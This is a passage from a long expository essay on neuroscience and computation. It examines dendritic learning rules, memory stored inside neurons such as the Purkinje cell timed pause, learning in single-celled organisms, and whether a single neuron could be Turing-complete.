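Von Hünerbein and colleagues describe a rule by Robert Urbanczik and Walter Senn in which other neurons provide the teaching signal. The model neuron has two compartments, a dendrite and a cell body. Ordinary inputs reach the dendrite through adjustable synapses, while the teaching signal reaches the cell body through fixed ones. Each dendritic synapse changes according to

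ΔW ∝ [φ(u) − φ(v*)] × r

Here u is the voltage at the cell body, v* is the voltage it would have if only the dendrite were driving it, φ converts a voltage into a firing rate, and r is the firing rate of the incoming axon. If the dendrite alone would make the cell fire 10 times a second and the teaching signal raises this to 30, the difference is positive and the active synapses grow stronger. Once the dendrite produces the right rate without the teaching signal, the difference is zero and learning stops.

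The error in this rule is the difference between two signals in the same cell, so it does not have to travel back through a network. A point neuron has only one voltage, so it could not keep the two signals separate. An extension of the rule compares the cell's activity with slightly older input, so that the dendrite learns to predict what the cell body will do next. With repeated learning, the dendrite can predict much further ahead than the short period over which any one synapse changes.

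Some observations of real neurons fit this picture. Von Hünerbein and colleagues cite recordings from freely moving animals in which dendritic spikes were several times as frequent as spikes at the cell body. They also cite evidence that inhibition near the cell body can suppress its firing while leaving the dendrites largely unaffected, and that the local voltage affects whether a synapse strengthens or weakens. These findings show that neurons have some of what the rule requires, but not that they combine these features in this way.

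In their review, von Hünerbein and colleagues also argue that dendrites are necessary mainly because they give synapses the local information needed for powerful learning. They point out that if a branched neuron is equivalent to a small artificial network, a network of point neurons can already do what it does. Urbanczik and Senn's rule needs only two compartments, so dendrites could be valuable for learning even if neurons in the brain never compute anything as complicated as parity.

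## What a neuron stores besides the strengths of its synapses

While an artificial network runs, its individual units keep no state of their own. An LSTM does retain information about earlier inputs in its memory units, and a transformer stores intermediate results for the text so far, which attention then reads. In both cases, the memory comes from the network's design, and running the network doesn't change its weights. A living neuron changes as it works, and some of these changes last hours or days longer than the activity that caused them.

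### How long a neuron's states last

Apart from the strengths of its synapses, a neuron has several kinds of state. Their lifetimes vary between cells, so the figures are rough.

| What changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|
| Voltage across the membrane | Tens of milliseconds |
| Open, closed and blocked states of ion channels | Milliseconds to seconds |
| Calcium concentration inside the cell | Tens of milliseconds to seconds |
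| Chemical modification of proteins | Seconds to hours |
| Number and kinds of ion channels in the membrane | Hours to days or longer |
| Gene expression (which genes the cell uses, and how much) | Hours to days or longer |

Fast changes in a neuron's state can trigger slower ones. When a neuron fires, calcium enters and activates enzymes, some of which attach phosphate groups to proteins. This process, phosphorylation, can make an ion channel open more or less easily. Other signals reach the nucleus and switch on genes, and the cell uses the resulting proteins to build new channels and receptors.

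A neuron can fire more or less readily in response to the same input when its channels change, even if its synapses stay the same. Neuroscientists call a lasting change of this kind intrinsic plasticity. For example, a cell that loses some of its potassium channels may need fewer active synapses to reach its threshold. In the formula for an artificial unit, this would mean a different bias b or a steeper function f. Training already adjusts the bias, so an artificial unit can represent a lasting shift in excitability. A shift that affects the whole cell adds only one number to the thousands stored in its synapses. A change confined to one dendritic branch adds more, because it alters how only that branch's inputs combine.

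Surrogate networks fitted to seconds of electrical activity cannot capture any of the slow states, from protein modification to gene expression. The compartmental model that Beniaguev and colleagues imitated has a fixed set of channels and no genes, so its output contains no information about such changes. Equally short recordings from a living cell would miss them too, because a change that takes an hour looks constant over a few seconds. The slow states matter more for storage than for the amount of calculation, because updating a variable once a second takes a thousandth of the work of updating it every millisecond.

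### A learned pause in Purkinje cells

The most detailed evidence that a neuron stores something specific outside its synapses comes from Purkinje cells, the large output neurons of the cerebellar cortex. Researchers study them through eyeblink conditioning, in which an animal repeatedly receives a neutral stimulus, such as a tone, followed at a fixed interval by a puff of air to the eye. Eventually the tone alone makes it blink, and the blink peaks about when the puff would have arrived.

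The signal for the tone reaches a Purkinje cell through roughly 200,000 parallel fibres, the axons of tiny granule cells, and the signal for the puff arrives through a single climbing fibre. Purkinje cells fire 40 to 80 times a second without any stimulus, and this firing inhibits the cells that trigger the blink. During conditioning, Purkinje cells learn to pause, which releases the blink. In *Acquisition, extinction, and reacquisition of a cerebellar cortical memory trace*, Jirenhed, Bengtsson and Hesslow (2007) found that the learned response of single Purkinje cells, like the animal's blink, disappears when the two stimuli are no longer paired and returns much faster than it was first learned when the pairing resumes.

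On the standard account, synapses store the interval. Different granule cells are active at different times after the tone, and the climbing fibre's signal weakens the synapses that were active just before it. When the tone sounds again, the Purkinje cell receives less excitation at that point in the interval and stops firing.

*Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells* (Johansson, Jirenhed and colleagues, 2014) tested whether the cell needs this changing pattern of input. The researchers removed the forebrains of ferrets under anaesthesia, which leaves the cerebellum working but the animal permanently unconscious. They replaced the tone with direct electrical stimulation of the parallel fibres, at a steady 50 or 100 pulses a second, and the puff with electrical stimulation of the climbing fibre. They repeated this pairing every 15 seconds for several hours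 and recorded from 23 Purkinje cells in 19 ferrets.

Before training, the parallel-fibre pulses made the cells fire faster or had no effect. After training, all the cells paused, and the timing of the pause depended on the interval. The table gives average times in milliseconds from the start of the parallel-fibre stimulation.

| Trained interval | Cells | Pause begins | Firing is lowest | Pause ends |
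|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 10 | 13 | 79 | 193 |
| 200 | 7 | 48 | 146 | 298 |
| 300 | 6 | 73 | 260 | 477 |

The pause did not depend on how long the stimulation lasted. Trained cells gave much the same response to 8 pulses over 17.5 milliseconds, 31 pulses over 300 milliseconds and 81 pulses over 800 milliseconds. During the longest trains, they started firing again while the pulses continued. The researchers observed one cell for almost ten hours and trained it first at an interval of 200 milliseconds, then at 350. It ended up with two pauses, one for each interval.

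In *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram*, Gallistel, Johansson and colleagues (2022) later analysed individual trials from this and similar experiments. (An engram is the physical trace of a memory.) On a single trial, the pause was one unusually long gap between two spikes, and it started abruptly. It had looked gradual because earlier results were averaged over many trials. A single volley of spikes in the input fibres was enough to trigger the pause, and later volleys made no difference. The pause's start and end times both varied in proportion to the trained interval but were almost uncorrelated with each other from trial to trial. Gallistel and colleagues infer that the cell reads the stored interval twice, once to start the pause and once to end it.

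### Is the memory inside the cell?

These results are hard to explain by changes in synaptic strength alone. The electrode activated the same fibres at every pulse, so weakening their synapses should have reduced the cell's firing for as long as the pulses lasted, and strengthening them should have increased it throughout. Neither change would produce a pause that ends on time while an 800-millisecond train of pulses continues. Johansson and colleagues conclude that the main timing mechanism is inside the Purkinje cell.

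A circuit could explain the result if the electrode sent spikes backwards along the parallel fibres to the granule cells, which then produced the changing pattern that the standard account requires. In his doctoral thesis, *A Purkinje cell Timing Mechanism* (2015), which includes the 2014 paper, Johansson replies that such activity should have caused an extra spike in the recordings a couple of milliseconds after the first, and none appeared. He also argues that the circuit would have to generate the same pattern whether the electrode stopped after 17.5 milliseconds or kept triggering spikes in the fibres every 10 milliseconds. This second argument is hard to answer because the later pulses should have disrupted any delicate pattern.

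The timing could also come from inhibitory neurons that the parallel fibres activate. Johansson and colleagues blocked this inhibition with the drug gabazine in seven trained cells, and the pause remained largely intact. However, those cells had learned to respond to stimulation of the forelimb, and the signal from the forelimb passes through the granule cells, where it could pick up a time pattern. Excluding both explanations requires gabazine and direct stimulation of the parallel fibres in the same cell. The thesis shows this combination in only three cells, all trained at 150 milliseconds. The pause survived in all three, but this is a small sample for such an important step in the argument.

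Further drug tests indicate how the cell might produce the pause. Blocking AMPA receptors, which carry most of the ordinary excitation, had no effect on it. Earlier computer models of timing inside the cell relied on another glutamate receptor, mGluR1, and on potassium channels that open in response to calcium. Johansson blocked that receptor and three types of those channels, and the pause persisted, although blocking one of the channel types weakened it slightly. However, a drug that blocks the receptor mGluR7 reduced or abolished the pause. This receptor can trigger a chemical signal that opens Kir3 channels, which let potassium out of the cell and so lower its voltage. The group reported in *Kir3 channel blockade in the cerebellar cortex suppresses performance of classically conditioned Purkinje cell responses* that blocking Kir3 channels also weakened the pause.

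The drugs may also have acted on neighbouring cells or on the ends of the parallel fibres. If blocking mGluR7 made the fibres release more glutamate, the extra excitation could have hidden the pause. Johansson objects that this would also have raised firing during the rest of the stimulation, and firing did not rise. Even if the drugs acted only on the Purkinje cell, the results show only what the cell needs to produce the pause, so the interval itself could be stored elsewhere in the cell.

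Johansson suggests how molecules could store an interval. The start of the input triggers a group of "recorder" proteins to change shape in a fixed order, from an inactive state through shapes A, B and C. When the climbing fibre fires, it acts on whichever shape is then most common and so selects proteins that open Kir3 channels after a matching delay. An interval of 150 milliseconds might select only proteins of type A, while one of 215 milliseconds might select a mixture of A and B. This would explain why conditioning fails at intervals below about 100 milliseconds, when all the recorders are still inactive, and how one cell could learn two pauses. Nobody has identified the recorder proteins. The review *Encoding Temporal Features of Skilled Movements* leaves open whether the timing is local or distributed across a circuit.

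The experiments do not show the thesis's further claim, that the brain can store many times more information than previously realized. In the cells trained at 300 milliseconds, the time of lowest firing had a standard deviation of about 14% of its average. If a cell can learn any interval from 0.1 to 2 seconds, the range over which animals learn to blink, and two intervals must differ by 30% to be distinguishable, the cell can store one of about 12 values, which is less than 4 bits. Its 200,000 parallel-fibre synapses would hold 200,000 bits if each stored only one. Timing inside the cell would add much storage only if one cell could hold many intervals, each tied to a different input, but these experiments found at most two.

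### Learning in cells without a nervous system

Cells without synapses can also change their behaviour with experience. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021), in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, describe a long-standing consensus that single cells can learn to ignore a repeated stimulus but not that one stimulus predicts another. They argue for reconsidering whether single cells can learn such predictions, mainly because of experiments by Beatrice Gelber in the 1950s. Gelber repeatedly lowered a wire coated with bacteria into a dish of paramecia, single-celled organisms that eat bacteria. Afterwards, the paramecia gathered around a clean wire. Critics objected that bacteria left in the water could have attracted them.

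A different experiment paired a vibration with an electric shock until a paramecium avoided the vibration alone. According to *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms*, the experiment did not rule out pseudo-conditioning, in which shocks make a cell react more strongly to any disturbance. To rule this out, other cells must receive the same vibrations and shocks, but not paired together.

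The evidence for habituation, a declining response to a repeated stimulus, is much stronger. *Stentor coeruleus*, a trumpet-shaped pond organism about a millimetre long, contracts when jolted but gradually stops contracting if the jolts continue. In *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, a machine tapped the dish 60 times at intervals of one, two or three minutes, then tapped it another 60 times after a rest of one to five hours. The cells habituated faster the second time. The researchers followed 100 cells in each of 12 combinations of tapping interval and rest, which gave them 144,000 responses.

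One of the study's peer reviewers had long suspected that this effect, also known from earlier work, meant only that the cells hadn't fully recovered. The researchers therefore compared how fast the response was falling when it was equally strong in both series. If a cell stored only one fading quantity, equal responses would mean equal amounts of it, and the response should fall at the same speed both times. A faster fall in the second series requires a second stored quantity that fades more slowly. The results fit a chain of two such memories in a single cell.

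The chemistry of this learning partly resembles that of neurons. Rajan, Albright and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus*, conclude that habituation involves calcium signals and the phosphorylation of touch receptors spread over the cell. But they found that *Stentor* needs new proteins to forget, whereas animals generally need them to form lasting memories.

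Evidence that *Stentor* can also link two stimuli is recent and unsettled. Refractor reported on an experiment, not yet peer-reviewed, in which cells received a weak tap and then a strong one a second later, with a new pair every 45 seconds. Gershman told Refractor that there had been no earlier evidence of associative learning in *Stentor*.

Slime moulds, which can grow into a single giant cell with many nuclei, also habituate. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of slime-mould behaviour, describes an experiment in which slime moulds had to cross a bridge containing bitter quinine to reach food, and became less reluctant to cross over five days. Those habituated to quinine still avoided caffeine, and vice versa, so they were not simply tired or less sensitive to everything.

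In *The massed-spaced learning effect in non-neural human cells*, Kukushkin, Carney and colleagues (2024) tested whether such cells share a well-known feature of animal memory, that spaced practice works better than the same amount of practice all at once. They used two human cell lines with an added gene for luciferase, a light-producing enzyme. The cells make luciferase when CREB, a protein involved in forming memories in neurons, switches the gene on. As training, the researchers gave the cells drugs that activate signalling pathways used in learning. Four short pulses produced more luciferase, for longer, than one long pulse. According to *Humans, sea slugs, kidney cells*, a post about the study, the long pulse lasted as long as the four short ones combined and also activated several other components of memory formation less strongly.

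One of the two cell lines comes from a neuroblastoma, a tumour of immature nerve cells, so "non-neural" fits it only loosely. The experiment used light as a stand-in for memory, so it doesn't show that kidney cells have memories in the everyday sense. A fairly simple mechanism could produce the effect: if one step in the signalling chain saturates during a long pulse and recovers between short ones, four short pulses pass on more of the signal. The experiment does show that ordinary cell chemistry responds to the timing of its inputs and retains a trace of it, but this trace holds far less information than a set of synapses.

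### Gallistel's case against synaptic memory

Most neuroscientists think that long-term memories are stored in synapses. *What is memory?*, the introduction to a 2016 collection of articles, calls this a clear consensus. Much of the support comes from experiments that manipulate memories. *Bridging Synaptic and Epigenetic Maintenance Mechanisms of the Engram* cites work that erased a memory by disrupting the connections between the cells involved, and restored it by reconnecting or activating the same cells. Activating those cells while an animal learned something else created a false memory that linked the two experiences.

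The psychologist Randy Gallistel, who led the reanalysis of the Purkinje recordings, argues that the consensus is wrong and that molecules inside neurons store what an animal has learned. As *Cellular computation and cognition* summarizes his view, memories consist of facts, such as distances, durations and amounts, which associations alone cannot represent. A few pairings at a short interval might strengthen a synapse as much as many pairings at a longer one, so its strength would not reveal which interval the animal had experienced. This is a good argument against storing a duration in one synapse, but a weaker one against storing it in a large group of synapses, because in the standard account of the cerebellum, the interval depends on which synapses have weakened.

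Another argument concerns stability. According to *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, most synaptic proteins have half-lives of only two to five days, while some memories last for decades. The same review notes that a memory can outlast its molecules if the cell replaces them with others of the same kind. Proteins elsewhere in the cell also wear out, so turnover is a problem for Gallistel's theory too, unless the memory is stored in something as durable as DNA or in molecules that the cell continually renews.

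Direct evidence against the synaptic account is limited. *A computational passage-of-time model of the cerebellar Purkinje cell in eyeblink conditioning* cites experiments on the sea slug *Aplysia* and on cells of the mammalian hippocampus in which long-term memory did not always require changes in synaptic strength to persist. That leaves at least two possibilities, because the memory could be inside the cells or in the pattern of connections between them. Michele Pignatelli, Tomás Ryan and Susumu Tonegawa favour connections in their contribution to *What is memory?*

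The Purkinje results are Gallistel's best evidence, but they come from one research group, at Lund University, and Gallistel edited the 2014 paper for the journal that published it. Another laboratory could test them in a brain slice by silencing the circuit, releasing glutamate directly onto one Purkinje cell's dendrites, and injecting current in place of the climbing fibre's input. If the cell learned a timed pause, the circuit could not be the source of the timing. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because the climbing fibre may also deliver a chemical signal that injected current doesn't reproduce.

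To determine whether molecules or synapses store a memory, an experiment would have to change one without changing the other. Researchers would take a cell trained at 200 milliseconds and give the suspected memory molecules the form they have in a cell trained at 300, without altering its synapses. If the pause moved to 300 milliseconds with no further training, that would mean the molecules store the interval. Nobody can run this test until someone identifies the molecules, and a positive result would apply to only one kind of memory. For an animal's memory of a place or an event, the corresponding test would reverse every learned change in its synapses, including which cells they connect, and check whether the memory survives.

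## Whether a single neuron is Turing-complete

One version of the claim that a single neuron is Turing-complete is based on Gallistel's belief that neurons can write facts into molecules and read them back. This would give a neuron the read-write memory that every general-purpose computer needs. Other versions rely on proofs about whole networks, or on designs in which one unit performs the computations of many units in turn.

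### What Turing-completeness means

A Turing machine is an imaginary device that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an unlimited tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol from a finite list. A head reads one square at a time and is in one of a finite number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a fixed table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. The machine's output is what is on the tape when it stops.

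A type of system is Turing-complete, or universal, if it can be set up to compute any function that a Turing machine can compute, given unlimited memory and time. *An RNA-Based Theory of Natural Universal Computation* (Akhlaghpour, 2020) stresses that the setup must not limit memory in advance. For example, a program that checks whether the brackets in a text are balanced must track how many are still open, and no fixed amount of memory is enough for every text.

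Around 1990, George Cybenko, Kurt Hornik and others proved that an artificial network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as desired, if the layer has enough units. This property, called universal approximation, is different from Turing-completeness. Each such network has a fixed number of inputs and no memory. A more demanding function or a closer approximation may need a new, larger network, whereas one universal Turing machine can run any program written on its tape.

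Solving a task that is not linearly separable is a much weaker achievement than Turing-completeness. Parity is one such task, and a lookup table with 1,024 entries computes it for ten inputs. Computing parity for an input of any length requires only two states, one for "odd so far" and one for "even so far". Akhlaghpour also warns against the common belief that implementing NAND, the logic gate from which engineers can build all the others, makes a system Turing-complete. A circuit of NAND gates without loops has a fixed number of inputs, so it can do no more than a lookup table.

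### What the term can mean for a physical device

No physical device has an unlimited tape. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 137 billion bits, so it can be in at most 2 to the power of 137 billion states. Because that number is finite, the laptop is a finite-state machine.

A machine with a fixed number of states cannot check whether brackets balance in strings of any length. Suppose it has N states and reads a series of opening brackets. There are N + 1 possible counts from 0 to N, so at least two of them, say 3 and 5, must leave the machine in the same state. If three closing brackets follow, it gives the same answer in both cases, although the brackets balance only in the first.

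People call a laptop Turing-complete even though its memory is finite, because its design would also work with more memory. With another disk, the same program could check longer texts. Calling a neuron Turing-complete would have to mean that the cell has a mechanism with fixed rules that could carry out any computation given enough memory.

### Networks with unlimited precision

Stephen Kleene and Marvin Minsky showed that networks of McCulloch and Pitts's all-or-nothing neurons are equivalent to finite-state machines, as *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) recounts. In the early 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag overcame this limit with units whose output can be any fraction between 0 and 1. The activation function leaves numbers in this range unchanged and replaces negative numbers with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1.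 Siegelmann and Sontag proved that a recurrent network (one with loops) made of a fixed number of these units can simulate any Turing machine. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) explains that the network stores a tape of any length in the digits of a few units' outputs.

Cutting the tape at the head gives two stacks of symbols, and the machine only ever needs the top of each. If the symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on are 0s and 1s, with b₁ at the top, one unit can hold a whole stack as the number

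q = (2b₁ + 1)/4 + (2b₂ + 1)/16 + (2b₃ + 1)/64 + …

The network can then work with the stack using simple arithmetic:

- σ(4q − 2) gives the top symbol.
- 4q − (2b₁ + 1) removes the top symbol.
- q/4 + (2b + 1)/4 puts a new symbol b on top.

For the stack 1, 0, 1, q is 55/64, or about 0.86. Then 4q − 2 is about 1.44, which σ turns into 1, the correct top symbol. Removing that symbol leaves 7/16, the code for the stack 0, 1.

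Each symbol takes up two bits, so a 64-bit floating-point number, which has 53 significant bits, holds about 26 symbols. Noise lowers that limit much further, because removing a symbol multiplies any error by four. If q is off by 0.001, only the top four symbols are sure to be readable. A neuron's voltage is far too noisy to store a tape this way.

The proof also sets no limit on how long the network can run before it produces an output. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) points out that recurrent networks in practice have finite precision and perform a fixed number of operations per input symbol. Under those conditions, recurrent networks of threshold units can recognize only patterns that a finite-state machine can.

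Akhlaghpour raises the deeper objection that networks like Siegelmann and Sontag's are structurally unstable. Even without noise and with perfect precision, a tiny change in the equations would make the system behave completely differently, so neither people nor evolution could produce one. Cristopher Moore, who proved early universality results of this kind, conjectured in 1998 that no structurally stable system with a fixed number of variables is universal. If he is right, a neuron described by a fixed set of voltages and concentrations isn't universal either, but nobody has proved the conjecture.

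*On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy* (2023) cites proofs that recurrent networks with limited precision are Turing-complete when they have a separate memory that can grow, or a stack. The part that reads and writes the memory can be tiny. Yurii Rogozhin designed a universal Turing machine with four states and six symbols, so its rule table has at most 24 entries.

Artificial networks are also Turing-complete under similar assumptions. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) proves this for the transformer, also assuming unlimited precision. Turing-completeness therefore does not distinguish brains from today's AI systems.

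### The Oak Ridge proof for spiking networks

Date, Schuman and colleagues (2021) proved in *Neuromorphic Computing is Turing-Complete* that networks of spiking neurons are Turing-complete. Neuromorphic computers have hardware that imitates networks of neurons. Each neuron in their model has a threshold and a leak, and each synapse has a weight and a delay.

The proof uses the fact that every function a Turing machine can compute can be built from three basic functions and three ways of combining them. The basic functions return a constant, add one to a number, or pick one number from a list. They are combined by feeding the output of some functions into another, repeating a step a given number of times, or trying 1, 2, 3 and so on until a function returns zero. Date and colleagues designed a circuit for each of these six. To add one to x, for example, one neuron sends x, another sends 1,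 and a third adds them and fires with the value x + 1.

Real spikes do not carry values like x + 1. Date and colleagues let each spike carry a whole number to keep the circuits simple, and note that a real system could encode numbers in patterns of spikes. Their neurons also have no leak, so they hold a number exactly until they fire. The model allows infinitely many neurons, but each circuit in the proof needs only finitely many. The unlimited memory therefore comes from neurons that can hold whole numbers of any size, much as it comes from unlimited digits in Siegelmann and Sontag's network.

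To store a number, a circuit puts it into a neuron with a very high threshold M, and later adds M to make the neuron fire. If the number is larger than M, the neuron fires too early, so each circuit can handle numbers only up to its own M. For some computations, there is no way to work out in advance how large the numbers will get, and the proof does not resolve this problem.

The neurons have delays, but the proof doesn't use them. Date and colleagues write that they do not mean to suggest wider implications for computing in general. ORNL was less cautious in its summary of the work, last updated in 2022, where it claims the proof essentially shows that neuromorphic computing can do everything today's computers can do. Even on that reading, the result applies to networks with as many neurons as the task requires.

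### One unit that does the work of many

A single unit can replace a whole network if it computes the network's units one after another. Stelzer, Röhm and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Networks using a Single Neuron*, describe a unit whose output returns to it through several loops, each with its own delay. Its state x changes according to

dx/dt = −αx + f(a(t)), with a(t) = J(t) + b(t) + Σ M_d(t) × x(t − τ_d)

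Here J is the input data, b is a time-varying bias, and α determines how quickly the state decays. Each term in the sum is the unit's own state at a time τ_d earlier, multiplied by a time-varying signal M_d(t).

Stelzer and colleagues imitate a layer of 100 units by reading the neuron's state at 100 successive moments and treating each reading as the output of a different unit. During the next 100 moments, which represent the next layer, the loops return the earlier outputs and the signals M_d multiply them by the right weights. If the moments are far enough apart, the result is exactly an ordinary layered network. Connecting every unit in one layer to every unit in the next takes 199 loops, however many layers there are.

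In computer simulations with up to 400 units per layer, the design correctly classified 99.0% of MNIST digits and 55.0% of CIFAR-10 photographs, this time with all ten classes. But the unit only applies f repeatedly, while the loops store the previous layer's outputs and the changing signals supply the weights. Two fully connected layers of 100 units have 10,000 weights between them, so something outside the unit has to store them all and deliver each one at the right moment. Some of the first electronic computers similarly combined a small arithmetic unit with a memory of sound pulses travelling through tubes of mercury.

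Cai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Spiking Neural Networks Using a Single Neuron with Autapses*, do the same with a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. An autapse is a synapse that a neuron forms with itself, and some real neurons have them. In the model, a spike comes back through each autapse after a certain number of steps:

v(t) = τ × v(t − 1) × (1 − s(t − 1)) + input + Σ w_d × s(t − d)

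Here v is the neuron's voltage, s is 1 if the neuron fired and 0 if it didn't, τ is the fraction of the voltage that remains after each step, and w_d is the weight of the autapse with delay d. The factor 1 − s(t − 1) resets the voltage after a spike.

When the neuron imitated a two-layer network with 256 units per layer, it reached 98.2% accuracy on MNIST. When it imitated a convolutional network, which applies the same weights across an image, it reached 37.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.3% for an ordinary spiking network. Each pass through the training data also took about 51 minutes instead of 17 seconds.

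In most of these experiments, an autapse's weight could change at every step, but no known synapse can change its weight on such a schedule. Cai and colleagues tested a more realistic version in which autapses with the same delay always have the same weight. With 64 delays, the MNIST score fell only from 96.4% to 94.7%. This version still uses different weights for the image at each step, so the neuron needs an outside mechanism to switch its inputs.

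Cai and colleagues report that their design reduces the memory for the network's state from 8 kilobytes to 4 bytes. Four bytes can hold the voltage but not all the spikes travelling through the autapses, which are also part of the system's memory. The researchers also calculate that the neuron carries 64 times as much information as each neuron in an ordinary layer. They got this figure by dividing the information in the correct answers by the number of neurons, which is 64 in the ordinary layer, so it does not measure how much the neuron stores.

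Neither design shows that a single unit is Turing-complete, because each imitates a network of a size fixed in advance. Adding longer delays and more stored weights would allow either design to imitate a larger network, but all of the extra memory would be outside the unit's own state.

### Computing with molecules

Chemical reactions inside a cell are another possible route to Turing-completeness. David Soloveichik, Matthew Cook and colleagues showed in 2008 that a set of reactions can simulate any Turing machine if occasional errors are allowed. The tutorial *Computing with Chemical Reaction Networks* (2018) explains how this works using a counter machine, which has a finite list of instructions and a few counters that hold whole numbers. The machine can add one to a counter, subtract one, or check whether a counter is at zero, and these operations are enough to make it Turing-complete.

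In the chemical version, the number of C molecules is a counter's value, and a single molecule q marks the current instruction. The reaction q → q′ + C adds one to the counter and moves to instruction q′. q subtracts one by reacting with a C molecule and using it up. If there are no C molecules, q turns into q″ by itself, which signals that the counter is at zero.

However, q can turn into q″ even when C molecules remain. To make this unlikely, the reaction must be very slow, so that q nearly always meets a C molecule first. If it is 100 times slower than q's reaction with the last C molecule, the machine wrongly registers zero about 1% of the time when one molecule is left. Keeping the total risk below 1% over a million such checks would require it to be about 100 million times slower than the reaction with that molecule.

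*Deterministic Function Computation with Chemical Reaction Networks* (2012) proves that reactions that must always reach the right answer can compute only a limited class of functions, including addition but not multiplication.

Counting molecules also stores information very inefficiently. A 40-bit counter must count to about a trillion, which is more than the number of protein molecules in a typical mammalian cell. A strand of RNA, the molecule that carries copies of genetic information in cells, can hold 40 bits in 20 building blocks, because each block is one of four kinds and so holds two bits. The strand can also grow, which is why Akhlaghpour considers RNA and DNA the most promising places to look for a universal computer in a cell.

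### Akhlaghpour's RNA computer

Akhlaghpour based the proposal on combinatory logic, a system from the 1920s that computes by rearranging strings of symbols. One rule turns Kxy into x, deleting y. Another turns Cxyz into xzy, and a third turns Bxyz into x(yz). With a fourth rule that copies a symbol or a bracketed group, these three rules can simulate any Turing machine.

In the proposed system, short RNA sequences represent K, C and B. An enzyme for each rule finds its sequence, cuts the strand at fixed distances from it and joins the pieces in a new order. Matching brackets would be hard for an enzyme to find, but RNA can pair them by itself. If the opening and closing brackets are complementary sequences, they bind to each other and the strand between them forms a loop, which the enzyme can treat as one unit. One version of the model omits the copying rule because the cell can keep making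 new strands from its DNA.

Akhlaghpour proved mathematically that these rules can compute anything a Turing machine can. It is only a conjecture that cells contain such a system. The enzymes are hypothetical, and nobody has observed a cell running a general-purpose program this way. Such a system would give a purpose to the large amounts of RNA that cells make but don't use to build proteins. Biologists dispute what this RNA does. Akhlaghpour acknowledges that there is little evidence of RNA edited as heavily as the theory requires, but argues that current methods could easily miss it because researchers usually discard sequences that don't match the genome.

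Speed is a serious problem. Adding two numbers in this system takes around 10,000 cuts and joins. The spliceosome, which cuts sections out of RNA in real cells, needs about 30 seconds for two cuts and one join. At that rate, one addition would take more than a day if the steps happened one after another. Many steps could happen at once, but Akhlaghpour agrees that thinking would require either much more efficient programs or extremely fast editing. RNA also lasts only about seven hours on average, so the cell would have to write long-term memories back into DNA.

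If the theory is right, it applies to cells in general. Akhlaghpour suggests that the same system guides the development of embryos and the behaviour of single-celled organisms. A neuron would then be Turing-complete in the same sense as a liver cell, for reasons unrelated to its dendrites.

### Where the claim about single neurons comes from

The phrase "neurons are Turing complete" often refers to many neurons working together. The text of *Neurons are Turing Complete*, a lecture slide from Middlesex University, is about groups of connected neurons and adds "given enough neurons", though the title is easy to misread as a statement about each neuron. Another slide, *Turing Complete*, gives the reasoning: a system is universal if it can implement a finite-state machine and an infinite tape. This argument is sound for a network that can keep growing.

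*Your Cortex Contains 17 Billion Computers*, a discussion on the website MetaFilter, quotes the argument that if a brain is a computer because it resembles a neural network, then a neuron that resembles such a network must be a computer too. A reader objected that what a network of neurons can do doesn't show whether one neuron is a computer.

The argument is also weak because the networks that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate a pyramidal cell have a fixed size and no loops, so they are not Turing-complete themselves. Resembling one of them cannot make a neuron Turing-complete. TwinProp's developers called pyramidal cells "general-purpose" because of its results, but those results also concern tasks of fixed size.

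None of these proofs is about a living neuron. Evidence that some cells store information outside their synapses makes a chemical memory more plausible, but the best example, the timed pause in Purkinje cells, involves only a few bits. To support the claim that a living neuron is Turing-complete, researchers would have to find a memory in the cell that can grow and a mechanism that reads and rewrites it according to general rules.

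### Rule 110 and the limits of universality

Even if researchers found such a mechanism, it would reveal very little about how capable a neuron is, because extremely simple systems are also universal. Rule 110 is a row of squares that are each either 1 or 0. At every step, each square takes a new value that depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
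|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the centre | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Cook, who also worked on the chemical result, proved that Rule 110 can simulate any Turing machine if the row is long enough and starts with the right pattern. Each square only applies a lookup table with eight entries, and the memory comes from the length of the row. A universal system can therefore consist entirely of parts that are far from universal.

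Rule 110 is one of many universal systems. The *‘computability’ directory* on Gwern Branwen's website lists many papers on them, including a 2023 proof by Thomas Hull and Inna Zakharevich that folding flat origami is Turing-complete. Akhlaghpour argues that evolution may well have found universality because it is so useful and so easy to achieve. But that ease also makes universality weaker evidence of what a system can do in practice.

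Turing-completeness places no limit on how long a computation takes. Suppose a neuron could act as the head of a Turing machine, with one spike per step and 100 spikes a second. A billion-step calculation would take it almost four months, whereas an ordinary processor could finish in about a second. If noise gave each step a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, the neuron would also make about a thousand mistakes unless it used extra steps to correct them.

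A device can also be useful without being universal. An image classifier with a fixed number of layers and no loops is not Turing-complete, but it can recognize thousands of kinds of objects in a fraction of a second. A row of squares following Rule 110 could in principle run the same classifier, but it would need a vast number of squares and steps.

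## Whether the extra complexity matters in a network of neurons

A network can be far more capable than its parts, as Rule 110 shows, but it can also leave much of their ability unused. If a brain built from simpler neurons would behave the same way, most of the complexity inside each neuron would be irrelevant to the brain's computing power. Some researchers test this by modeling real cells and circuits with simple neurons and comparing the models with recordings. Others build artificial networks from units with dendrites and check whether they learn better than ordinary networks.

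### Predicting one cell's response

In the late 2000s, neuroscientists held competitions to find which models best predict the spikes of a living neuron. *How Good Are Neuron Models?* (Gerstner and Naud, 2009) discusses the results. In the main task, experimenters injected a fluctuating current into the cell body of a pyramidal cell in a brain slice. Entrants received the current and some of the recorded spikes, and had to predict when the cell fired during the rest of the recording.

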